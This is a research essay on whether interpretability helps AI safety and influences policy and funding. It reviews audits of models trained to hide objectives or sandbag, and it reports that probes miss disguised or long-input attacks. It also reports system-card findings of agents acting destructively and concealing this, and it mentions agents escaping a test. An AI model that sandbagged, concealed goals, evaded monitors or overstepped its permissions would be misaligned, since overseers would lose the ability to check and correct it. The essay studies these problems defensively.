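In March 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic published an audit that tested whether teams could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to have one and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Developers often train a language model by using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers. Reward models make mistakes, and the audited model's objective was to do whatever it predicted they would score highly, whether or not users wanted it.

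Three of the four teams found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the objective.

The fourth team lacked both the training data and the weights, so the result can't show which of them made the difference. The researchers also found that semantic search, which looks for text by meaning, was a good baseline. An investigator can enter a suspicion, such as "pleasing the grader", and get back the training documents that discuss it, without studying the model's internals. The audit is therefore good evidence that investigators need more than chat access to the model, but weaker evidence that they need interpretability.

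The audit was also easier than real auditing in one respect. The only model investigated did contain something hidden, so a team inclined to suspect every model would still have been right.

### AISI's trial of sandbagging detection

AISI's own experiment, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), gave a team of testers five models, two of which sandbagged, or hid their ability, on at least one test. The other three did not, though two of them had odd habits that might draw suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the testers had to identify both sandbagging models without flagging any of the others.

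In the first round, the testers had 160 person-hours and could use black-box methods and probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each model would average two and a half. They wrongly labelled all three non-sandbagging models as sandbaggers, and the only model they recommended for release was a sandbagger. In a second round of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly.

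AISI tried ten methods in all, some of them only after the testers had learned which models were which:

| Method | What it relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Outputs | Missed one sandbagger and cast suspicion on innocent models |
| Changing the prompt to raise scores | Outputs | Didn't separate sandbaggers from innocent models |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Outputs | No help |
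| Deception probes | Internal states | Clear signal on one sandbagger, none on the other, some false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes (afterwards) | Internal states | About as useful as deception probes |
| Adding noise to internal states (afterwards) | Internal states | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders (afterwards) | Internal states | Some suspicious features, but unclear if they would have helped |
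| Training on one correct answer to the same test | Ability to train the model | Recovered the hidden ability in both sandbaggers, but some innocent models improved too |
| Training on a different test | Ability to train the model | Worked only on the model that sandbagged broadly |
| Training the model not to refuse | Ability to train the model | No help |

Probes were arguably the best method in the first round. They gave one sandbagging model high deception scores across many tests, and no other model scored so consistently high. The testers saw these scores but didn't rely on them because they couldn't tell what the probes were responding to.

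The testers had good reason to be careful. Double negatives triggered the probes in two models, and the probe on the other sandbagging model turned out to be useless. They discovered this by telling the model to underperform and seeing that the probe's score didn't rise. But passing that check wasn't enough to make them trust a probe, so they had no good way to recognise the correct answer they had.

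The most useful method overall was training a model on one correct answer to the test. This would have raised one sandbagging model's score by about 35 percentage points, though the testers ran out of time to try it during the trial. A model that wasn't sandbagging also gained 10 points on a science test, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The method requires permission to train the model but no understanding of what happens inside it. Like Anthropic's audit, the trial makes a stronger case for giving investigators deeper access than for any particular way of interpreting what they find.

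The trial can't provide reliable detection rates because it involved only one team of testers and ten models, including five from a practice round. The sandbagging models had also been trained directly to underperform, and a model that came to underperform on its own might be easier or harder to catch. The rules encouraged overconfidence too, since winning required at least 90% confidence about each sandbagger. Even so, one mistake is hard to excuse. The testers were 95% confident that a model was sandbagging when it was an innocent copy of the weak model they had been given as a trusted reference, with added layers that did nothing.

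### Probes on Gemini's traffic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because an attacker's request can look a lot like a defender's. Having another language model read every request might double the cost if that model were as capable as the one it monitored, whereas a probe adds very little.

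The kind of simple linear probe that did so well on Gemma missed 99% of the attacks that researchers buried in very long inputs, made up mostly of computer code. The probe scores each word fragment and averages the scores. If 10 fragments out of 900,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.00001, which is practically the same as for a harmless input.

Kramár and colleagues instead chose a design that takes a weighted average of the scores within each stretch of 10 fragments, then uses the highest average. In the same example, the result would be 1. The drawback is that longer inputs have more stretches, and so more chances for a false alarm. One of the rejected designs, which used the highest-scoring fragments, flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

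The table compares the two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers asked to read each request.

| | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in very long inputs | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed in longer conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks missed after an AI disguised them | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
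| Harmless short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long inputs flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Overall error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms every language model they tested, but in their results its overall error is 2.5%, slightly higher than that of Flash or the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

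The probes' main advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. In a combined system, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. This system had a lower error than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap, and it cost roughly a fiftieth as much.

If attacks are rare, most of the probe's flags will be false alarms, so it is useful to have Flash recheck them. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of people who keep adapting their attacks.

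Google used these findings when it put probes into user-facing Gemini products. Of the four tests of maturity, these probes pass the test of use in practice and, because they need so little compute, the test of advantage over baselines. They weren't designed to explain anything, and they miss too many disguised attacks to provide strong assurance.

### What internals add before release

Anthropic also examines model internals before it releases a model. An early case was its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. When researchers suppressed internal representations linked to the model's suspicion that it was being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. They could not have made that comparison with behavioural tests alone.

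The practice had expanded by April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document reporting how it tested the model. According to *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of the card, Anthropic added a 24-hour period of alignment testing before making the model available in its own agentic tools, and interpretability researchers took part.

According to the same summary, the model's internal states regularly contained representations of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation while it misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. Similarly, Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware of overstepping as it did so.

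These findings add information that is hard to get from a behavioural test. If an AI agent deletes a customer's backup files while trying to free up disk space, for example, the test records the deletion but not whether the agent knew it was forbidden. Clearer instructions might solve the problem if the agent didn't know, but probably wouldn't if it did.

A model's internals can also suggest what causes its behavior. *Overview*, from the same online summary, reports that representations of positive emotion made Mythos Preview act more impulsively and deliberate less. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic again studied the effect of suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.

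All of this depends on the labels being right, but a feature labelled "concealment" might respond only to hidden files in a folder. The company making these judgements also has a product to sell, and few outsiders have the access needed to repeat the work.

It is harder to show that interpretability readings affect decisions. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations came to light. Those incidents are evidence from behaviour rather than from interpretability.

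The November card for Mythos 5.2 kept the rating at "low" and again included white-box work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the rating but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for its risk categories and then decides on "vibes". If there is no stated rule for how much a worrying internal reading should count, outsiders can't tell whether such a reading has ever delayed a release.

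### Does a working probe mean that anyone understands the model?

Kramár and colleagues improved their probes by trying many designs, training each from 100 random starting points and keeping the ones with the lowest error. One of the best probes came from AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system that automatically searches for better programs. It started from an existing probe and optimised its error rates, which required no theory of how Gemini represents a cyberattack.

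The best probes are also small neural networks, so a probe may compute something from Gemini's internal state that Gemini itself never computes. Barez and colleagues list probe complexity among the concerns about the method. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it learns those just as well, its success on the real labels is due more to the probe than to the model.

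Interpretability researchers can still claim some credit. Several of them worked on Google's probes, and the linear probe on Gemma showed that a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. As with any probe, this doesn't show that Gemma uses the information.

Whether that extra step matters depends on the task. Google's cybersecurity experts can label requests as attacks or not, so the team can measure how often a probe is wrong without knowing how it works. Nobody has a collection of real cases in which a model chose to hide its abilities, so AISI's testers had to use a substitute, which left them unsure what their probes had learned. Probes have therefore succeeded where understanding them is least necessary, and their success on Gemini's traffic is poor evidence that they would catch a deceptive model.

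### What the field's own survey concludes

Barez and colleagues published a survey in November 2026 on whether understanding how models work makes them safer. The survey is not independent of the assessments, because Bengio is one of its five senior advisers, and Barez and his co-author Sara Hooker both contributed to the second Singapore Consensus.

The survey reports real progress in the field. In 2014, researchers were inspecting what individual parts of an image classifier responded to. By mid-2024, they could extract features from language models with billions of weights. They had also traced some complete mechanisms, including induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the word "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next. Other researchers have worked out how very small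 models add whole numbers.

Barez and colleagues also describe uses in safety, such as editing the knowledge stored in a model, steering its behaviour and monitoring it. But they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic approaches are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that other methods handle badly, such as deception. Governments took an interest in the field mainly because of those failures. The survey also covers the risks of relying on the research, including false confidence and neglect of other safety work.

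They list evaluation among the open problems. The field's standards are still changing, and some researchers have called for claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. Barez and colleagues propose a shared framework for judging claims on five dimensions.

There is a good case for agreeing on how to measure success before closing the other gaps. DeepMind judged sparse autoencoders by how well they detected harmful requests. Anthropic's audit measured whether a team found the model's hidden objective, and the study with synthetic data measured how many known features the autoencoders recovered. A tool could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Until researchers agree on what to measure, they can't say whether a new tool is better than the last one, and bodies like AISI can't say how much to rely on it.

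### Claim by claim

| Claim | How it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Explanations can mislead (the Report, every full edition) | Supported. Autoencoders rebuilt made-up data fairly well from mostly wrong features |
| The tools are "rarely competitive" in performance (the Report, 2026) | Supported for sparse autoencoders on known targets. Probes come close to language models on accuracy and cost far less |
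| "Little use to date in production systems" (the Report, 2026) | Out of date if probes count as interpretability |
| White-box methods should have advantages in some situations (AISI's agenda, 2025) | Supported, though the testers couldn't make use of the advantage |
| Techniques can in some cases "suggest" what a model takes to be true (Singapore Consensus, 2026) | Consistent with the trial, where probes pointed to one sandbagger and not the other |
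| Unclear whether mechanistic methods have "unique, practical value" (Singapore Consensus, 2026) | Still unclear. Anthropic's readings of awareness are the best candidate |
| Interpretability could support stronger assurances of safety (the Report, 2026) | Not shown |

If probes count as interpretability, the Report's production claim was already out of date when it was published. Kramár and colleagues announced Google's deployment of probes in January 2026, after the Report's cut-off date but before its publication.

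The Report's statement is partly defensible because the Report lists interpretability separately from the monitoring of internal computations. Google's probes then count as monitoring, and there is still no public evidence that companies use sparse autoencoders, or other methods that try to explain a model's computations, in production. But a policymaker who read only that sentence could easily conclude that no company examines the internals of its running products, which was wrong by 2026.

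The "rarely competitive" verdict has held up better, but it should be limited to specific methods and tasks. A regulator who applied it to every white-box method might discourage companies from using a monitor that works and takes little compute. A regulator impressed by the probes might wrongly expect sparse autoencoders to do as well.

The claim about assurance has the least support. AISI's testers had the weights of all five models and still did no better than chance at detecting sandbagging, so a similar team's report that it found none would deserve little weight in a safety case. For now, Taylor and colleagues advise developers not to depend on detecting sandbagging. They recommend training each model on correct answers to the test, so that any hidden ability shows up in its score.

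## Did the assessments change what policymakers expected?

There is little sign that the assessments changed what policymakers expected. In 2025 and 2026, ministers and officials cited them on what AI can do and how people might lose control of it, but rarely, if ever, on how well anyone can interpret a model's internals. The clearest official statement about interpretability is in the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treats it as unfinished research. That view probably came from sources other than the Report. Policymakers may also not have overestimated interpretability to begin with, since none of the texts below treats it as ready to rely on.

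### How influence would show

A policy can match an assessment by coincidence, so similar wording isn't enough. The case for influence is strong if a policy text passes four checks:

1. Citation. The text names the assessment.
2. Specific judgement. The text repeats something particular to the assessment, such as the claim that interpretability tools are "rarely competitive" with simpler methods. A remark that AI is hard to understand doesn't count, because people were saying that long before 2024.
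3. Timing. The text came out after the assessment.
4. Rivals. No other source is a more likely origin.

For example, a regulator might tell companies not to base a safety case on interpretability and cite the Report's January 2025 edition as the reason. That would pass the first three checks, and probably the fourth. Timing alone is weak evidence, since almost every AI policy of the past two years came after one of these assessments.

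### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a good place to look for the assessments' influence, because its drafters had to turn opinions about AI safety into instructions for companies. The European Commission released the voluntary code (CSET, 2025) on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models.

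That chapter doesn't use the word "interpretability" or cite the Report, though it does refer companies to another outside document, a RAND report on protecting model weights.

Some passages come close to addressing interpretability. The drafters list a lack of "explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of large-scale risk. They also say that evaluators, including independent ones, should have adequate access to a model, including, where appropriate, its activations (the internal states that probes read). This access provision benefits interpretability researchers.

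But the drafters don't say what evaluators should do with the activations. Their examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing and model organisms, none of which depends on reading a model's internals. To stop a model from hiding its abilities in a test, they suggest further training and better prompts. AISI's sandbagging trial, published later that year, also found training more useful than probes. The drafters do recommend techniques that increase transparency, but their example is written reasoning that reflects the model's "inner workings".

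The Code therefore passes only the check on timing. Its provision on activations resembles the January 2025 edition's discussion of secure access for researchers, but Casper and his co-authors had already argued for such access in 2024.

The omission is surprising because the drafters certainly had access to the Report's assessment of interpretability. Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups, and Daniel Privitera, one of that group's two vice-chairs, became a special adviser to him on the Report's 2026 edition. Marietje Schaake, who chaired another group, was a senior adviser on that edition.

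One explanation that circulated during the drafting is that the Code should specify outcomes and leave the methods to companies. The final text fits this, since it requires companies to carry out evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. If white-box tests became the best way to catch sandbagging, companies would arguably have to use them even if the Code did not change. Drafters might well have chosen this wording because they thought interpretability was promising but immature, or without having thought about interpretability at all.

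### What British ministers cite

British ministers often cite AISI. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026 (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, said AISI had reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities over 18 months and was tracking abilities that would "test the limits of human control". Another peer quoted AISI's warning that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

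Written answers follow the same pattern. As AI minister, Narayan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI's role was to gather evidence on unintended behaviour by AI systems so that the government could understand the risks. Narayan said in another answer that AISI had tested more than 30 models. In July 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI gave the government "the best understanding of model capabilities" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

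All these statements cite AISI for its findings on capabilities and control, and none covers how reliable interpretability is. British ministers may have raised the subject elsewhere, and a short answer about superintelligence is an unlikely place to discuss probes. Still, the statements suggest that ministers value AISI mainly as a tester of models. AISI's judgements about interpretability are in its 2025 research agenda, which is much less useful to a minister answering a question in Parliament.

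Politicians pay attention to incidents as well as assessments. In September 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent Narayan a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance*. The first issue it raises is that several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July. An incident like that may change what members of Parliament expect from safety research more than a paragraph in a scientific review could.

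### Summit declarations and official summaries

The governments that commissioned the Report wanted it to inform the Paris summit of February 2025. The January edition came out less than two weeks before, which left diplomats little time to use it, though the interim edition had been available since May 2024.

Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* describes the Paris declaration, the summit's main text, as a call for inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe AI. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. Britain houses the Report's secretariat, so even the government closest to the Report did not sign.

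Before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the Report's findings "will inform discussions" at the summit. Because the announcement came beforehand, it is not evidence that the findings had an effect. Common Dreams reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped more than 80 nations would endorse the summit's declaration. A declaration that needs the agreement of so many governments is unlikely to assess specific interpretability methods such as sparse autoencoders.

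The news coverage doesn't make clear whether either declaration mentions interpretability. Even if one did, a general call for transparent or trustworthy AI could have had many sources other than the assessments.

The two ministers' forewords to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), by Narayan and Vaishnaw, are more informative. Neither mentions interpretability. Narayan calls the Report "an essential tool" for policymakers. Vaishnaw highlights model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if its model reaches a certain level of ability. He calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature".

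The Australian Department of Industry's summary, a web page titled *International AI safety report 2026* and last updated in June 2026, is similar. It repeats the Report's findings that capabilities have improved, that AI is causing real harm and that progress by 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate. Australia's case passes the checks on citation, specific judgement and timing for these main messages, so the Report clearly reaches governments. But the summary has room for only a few points from a 220-page document, and it leaves out interpretability.

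Officials in Singapore recommended the first Singapore Consensus to other governments in a 2025 article, *Strengthening global AI Safety*. They describe it as "a common language" that could help countries in Southeast Asia coordinate research and regulation. They don't mention interpretability. Their praise is also weak evidence of influence, because Singapore's government convened the conference that produced the document.

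### The US AI Action Plan and its rival sources

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". It argues that experts often can't explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and that this unpredictability makes models hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake.

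The White House treats interpretability as a research problem. It calls for "fundamental breakthroughs", a government research programme and an event where academics would test AI systems for transparency and other properties. The section does not imply that an agency could use interpretability today to approve a model.

This is consistent with the Report's January 2025 edition, which had called techniques for explaining a model's outputs "severely limited" six months earlier. The section on interpretability doesn't cite the Report, but it has no citations at all, so we can't infer much from the omission. However, at least two other sources could explain the section just as well as the Report does.

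*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes much the same argument as the White House. Amodei writes that developers don't know precisely why a model makes its choices, so they can't confidently predict or rule out bad behaviour. He says this is one reason people don't use AI in many financial and safety-critical settings, where a few mistakes could be very harmful.

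Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, try to fix what they found, and scan it again. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

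He wanted governments to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, so that democracies would have a lead of a year or two and could use part of it to work on interpretability. He also wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. But he opposed making these tests compulsory, because the practice was so "nascent and undeveloped" that it wasn't clear what a law should require.

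The Report had also called the research "nascent" in May 2024 and January 2025, and it broadly agreed with Amodei about how little interpretability could do at the time. The main difference is that Amodei set dates for success and told governments why they should hurry. The Action Plan is closer to his essay than to the Report in that respect, though the White House wants interpretability mainly so it can use AI more, while Amodei is mainly worried about the danger.

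Amodei might not be the source either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) sent the government its proposals for the plan on 14 March, before his essay came out. In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, MacKenzie (2025) wrote for the group that the plan included several proposals it had shared with the administration, including research on interpretability and control. An advocacy group has an obvious reason to point out such a match, and the match doesn't show that the White House got the idea from ARI. Both ARI and Amodei may have been repeating what many people in Washington already thought.

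Commentary on the plan suggests that discussion of interpretability in Washington drew more on companies than on official assessments. The American Enterprise Institute's article *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes an Anthropic blog post to explain why interpretability matters. ARI's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), written for policymakers a month after the plan, relies on research from AI companies and universities and names none of the official assessments.

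ARI's guide still comes to a similar conclusion to the Report's. It calls mechanistic interpretability "precise but impractical" and tells policymakers not to expect a complete understanding of advanced models. It cites, for example, a feature that researchers had labelled as detecting words that start with S but that often failed to respond to "short". Anyone who reads the same research can reach the same cautious view, so the Report might not have influenced even a policy that repeats its judgement fairly closely.

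In the guide, ARI also suggests tax credits or preference in government purchasing for models whose developers can demonstrate that they understand them. The assessments' warnings would be useful here, because someone would have to decide whether a developer's explanation was correct, and a convincing but wrong explanation could earn the company money.

### The American role in the Report

The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list nominations by the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China but not the United States.

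Bengio said in February 2026 that the US government had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to endorse the final version. The reason isn't public. The government may have disliked the content or been avoiding international agreements in general.

The United States' decision not to "sign" the Report probably had little practical effect on it. Nominating governments don't endorse the Report's findings, so the United States wasn't withholding an endorsement. American academics still helped write the 2026 edition, and American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, reviewed it.

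The Action Plan's section on interpretability doesn't cite the 2025 edition, and the US absence from the 2026 edition can't explain that, because the 2025 edition did have an American nominee. The US government, which left the panel, had given interpretability its own section in a national plan, while officials in Australia, India and Singapore who promoted the assessments didn't mention interpretability. Governments can evidently take an interest in interpretability without taking part in an assessment, and taking part doesn't guarantee that they will.

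| Text | Is interpretability mentioned? | Available or research? | Does it cite an assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, July 2025 | No, though evaluators may get access to activations | Neither | No |
| British ministers' remarks in Hansard and written answers, 2025–2026 | Not in the remarks that cite AISI | Neither | AISI's findings on capabilities and control |
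| Forewords by Narayan and Vaishnaw, in Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | No | Neither | They introduce the Report |
| Singapore officials' article, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, 2025 | No | Neither | It promotes the Singapore Consensus |
| Australian Department of Industry web page, updated 2026 | No | Neither | It summarises the Report |
| White House action plan, July 2025 | Yes, in its own section | Research | Not in that section |

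### Influence through conversation

Published texts may not show whether the assessments changed what policymakers expected. The Report is intended to start serious conversations among policymakers, and Bengio doesn't claim that it leads directly to laws. In an interview with the AI news site Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), he said that he didn't expect treaties from the New Delhi summit, but that international coordination "can be informal" and such events help it happen. He has also said that opinion and theory drove the debate about AI risk when governments commissioned the first edition, and that the discussion has since become more mature.

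The assessments could plausibly have changed policymakers' expectations through several channels. Each of the 29 governments chose someone to comment on a draft of the 2026 edition, and that person could brief colleagues long before publication. In Britain, Narayan told Parliament that the government assesses AI's strategic implications partly through AISI's work. In the EU, Bengio could explain the evidence to the Code's other drafters in person.

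A shared vocabulary could also help officials question companies. An official who knows the difference between a probe and a full explanation of a model can ask much better questions than one who has only heard that a company "looks inside" its AI.

Some of the most valuable influence would not show up in policy texts. Suppose an official reads in a draft of the Report that explanations of a model can be convincing but wrong. Six months later, a colleague proposes that companies certify their models as safe by inspecting the internals, and the official talks him out of it. The assessment has prevented a bad rule, but the published policy doesn't mention interpretability, so readers can't distinguish it from a policy written by people who had never heard of the subject.

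### Can anyone disprove it?

The main objection to the argument that the assessments influenced policymakers is that it may be impossible to disprove from policy texts. If a citation counts as evidence of influence, and informal influence would leave no citation, then no policy text could count against the argument.

Some invented figures show where the problem lies. Suppose a reader starts out 20% confident that the Report influenced a particular policy.

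- The policy says that AI models are poorly understood. The chance of this is 90% if the Report influenced the policy and 80% if it didn't, because the idea is so common. The reader's confidence should rise only to 22%.
- The policy cites the Report's verdict on interpretability. The chance of this is 30% with influence and 1% without it. Confidence should rise to 88%.
- The policy contains no such citation. On the same figures, confidence should fall to 15%.

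So a single missing citation is weak evidence that the Report did not influence a policy. But if five separate policies all lacked a citation, a reader who began 20% confident that the Report influenced such policies in general should end up about 4% confident.

But this calculation assumes that influence often leads to a citation. Someone who believes the assessments influenced officials through conversation can reply that officials rarely cite what they learned in a briefing. If the chance of a citation is 1% with or without influence, the absence of citations is no evidence either way, and the reader's estimate stays at 20% however many policies she checks. Checking the texts can't weaken the claim in that case, because the claim no longer predicts anything about them.

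If the Report changed what policymakers expected, other evidence should reflect that. Drafts of a policy might show that an official removed a requirement after reading the Report, and briefing notes might repeat its conclusion. An unusual phrase such as "rarely competitive performance-wise" in a ministry's internal papers would also be a good clue that officials had drawn on the Report.

The most direct method would be to ask officials, before a new edition comes out, how likely it is that within five years a company will be able to show that a model has no hidden aims by examining its internals. Researchers could then give half of the officials the section on interpretability, ask everyone again, and compare how the two groups' answers changed. This would show whether the Report can change expectations, but not whether officials read that section without being asked.

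Tracing policymakers' views to a particular assessment will probably get harder. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its first report in time for a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A government that calls interpretability immature in 2027 could have got the idea from the UN panel, the Report, AISI, an AI company or its own scientists.

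## Did the assessments change what was funded?

There is little sign that the assessments changed what anyone funded. The most likely exception is AISI's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that made interpretability one of its research areas. But AISI chose those areas itself, and at the launch the British government cited the Report only on how fast AI is improving. Philanthropists and companies were already paying for interpretability research well before the first assessment came out.

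Two of the three efforts were meant to influence funding. The AI Security Institute published its agenda partly "to motivate support and funding across this research field". Casper and Mindermann explain that Singapore held its 2026 conference to encourage governments and companies to invest in safety research, so that the research keeps pace with AI's capabilities. The Report makes no recommendations, though a funder could still act on its findings.

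### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, as the UK government announced in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, known as alignment, and on controlling systems that might not. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors would back start-ups working on the same problems. Other partners included Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research.

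In February 2026 total funding rose to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute also joined. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and chose 60. If all £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average award was £450,000.

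In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government promised a second funding round for the summer of 2026. AISI later wrote on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The Report's second full edition came out 16 days before AISI announced the first round's awards, and the second Singapore Consensus came out five months after them. Neither could have had much influence on that round, and no second round has been held.

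### What AISI asked interpretability researchers to do

UK AISI's *Interpretability*, one of the fund's lists of research problems, describes four areas of work: detecting lies, preparing for future models, intervening on a model's internal states, and eliciting bad contexts.

AISI wants to know whether there are "universal lying mechanisms", internal processes that even a very advanced system would have to use to deceive anyone. A lie-detection probe that tracked such a mechanism would be hard to evade, because a model could avoid using the mechanism only by not deceiving anyone. Nobody knows if these mechanisms exist. If they don't, developers will need another argument that a detector built on today's models will still work on later ones.

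A lie detector for a chatbot also has to identify what the chatbot itself believes. Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the chatbot agrees out of politeness while internally representing the claim as false. It may also represent that the user believes the claim. A probe that had mistakenly learned to read the user's belief would make the chatbot look sincere. AISI asks whether researchers can distinguish the chatbot's belief from the user's, and both from an intent to deceive.

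Training a model against a lie detector might teach it to evade the detector. AISI points out that this can happen by accident, when a monitor's outputs leak into training.

AISI also suggests combining probes with interrogation, which it hadn't seen anyone try. An investigator might ask an AI agent "Did you delete the backup?" and check the probe as the agent answers. The question shows which claim the probe's reading is about, and the probe might detect a lie even if the answer is convincing.

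AISI is concerned that today's techniques may be too expensive to use on future models, may have unfixed faults, or may fail on systems more capable than people. One known fault is that sparse autoencoders can learn features with "holes". ARI described a feature for words starting with S that often missed "short". This happens partly because autoencoders are trained to keep few features active, so one that already has a feature for "short" can leave the general S feature off when that word appears. Someone using the S feature as a detector could not tell from its label that it had this gap.

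To prepare for systems with concepts that people lack, AISI suggests testing interpretability tools on chess programs that play better than any human and on models trained on biological data. It also wants to know what happens when a model does much of its reasoning without producing words. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by highlighting the words that activate it, so they have much less to highlight when a model reasons this way.

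AISI is blunter about interventions, writing that none of the methods for changing a model's internal representations while it runs has proved to be "a reliable, central technique". But it sees uses for one of them. Evaluators may test a version of a model without safety training to find out how much help the model could give with a biological weapon. If that version still refuses some questions, the test will underestimate the danger. Turning down its tendency to refuse might fix this.

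Another idea is to rewrite a test question until the model's representation of "this is a test" weakens, instead of suppressing the representation directly. A rewritten question is still a real input, so this might avoid the unnatural internal states behind the patching illusion.

The work on bad contexts addresses the problem that Irving, Bloom and Korbak described in January 2025, and the fund let people outside AISI apply for money to work on it.

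AISI says in *Our priority research areas* that the detail in each list mostly reflects where its staff and collaborators have worked so far, not how important the area is. So the length of the interpretability list isn't evidence that AISI planned to spend much on interpretability.

### How much of the money went to interpretability?

AISI's announcement of the awards describes the 60 projects as spanning fields "like mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and more" and gives three examples. It doesn't break down the projects or the money by research area.

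The first is Scientist AI, from Bengio's non-profit LawZero, which is supposed to be safe by design. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This shares some aims with interpretability, but LawZero is trying to build a system that is easier to read rather than read existing ones. In the second, economists study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. In the third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable.

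At least one award addresses a question on the interpretability list. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a two-year grant to Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping that will pay for five researchers to study how models detect that they are being tested. AISI's list cites Abdelnabi's earlier work on this subject three times. But the team could study much of it by observing how models behave, without using interpretability methods.

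Canada's share of the fund is just as hard to classify. In *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Brooks (2026) reports that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) committed $1 million and chose four projects, each of which gets $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. The programme's directors hope the projects will help make AI systems "safe, trustworthy and interpretable", but Brooks doesn't describe any of the four as interpretability research.

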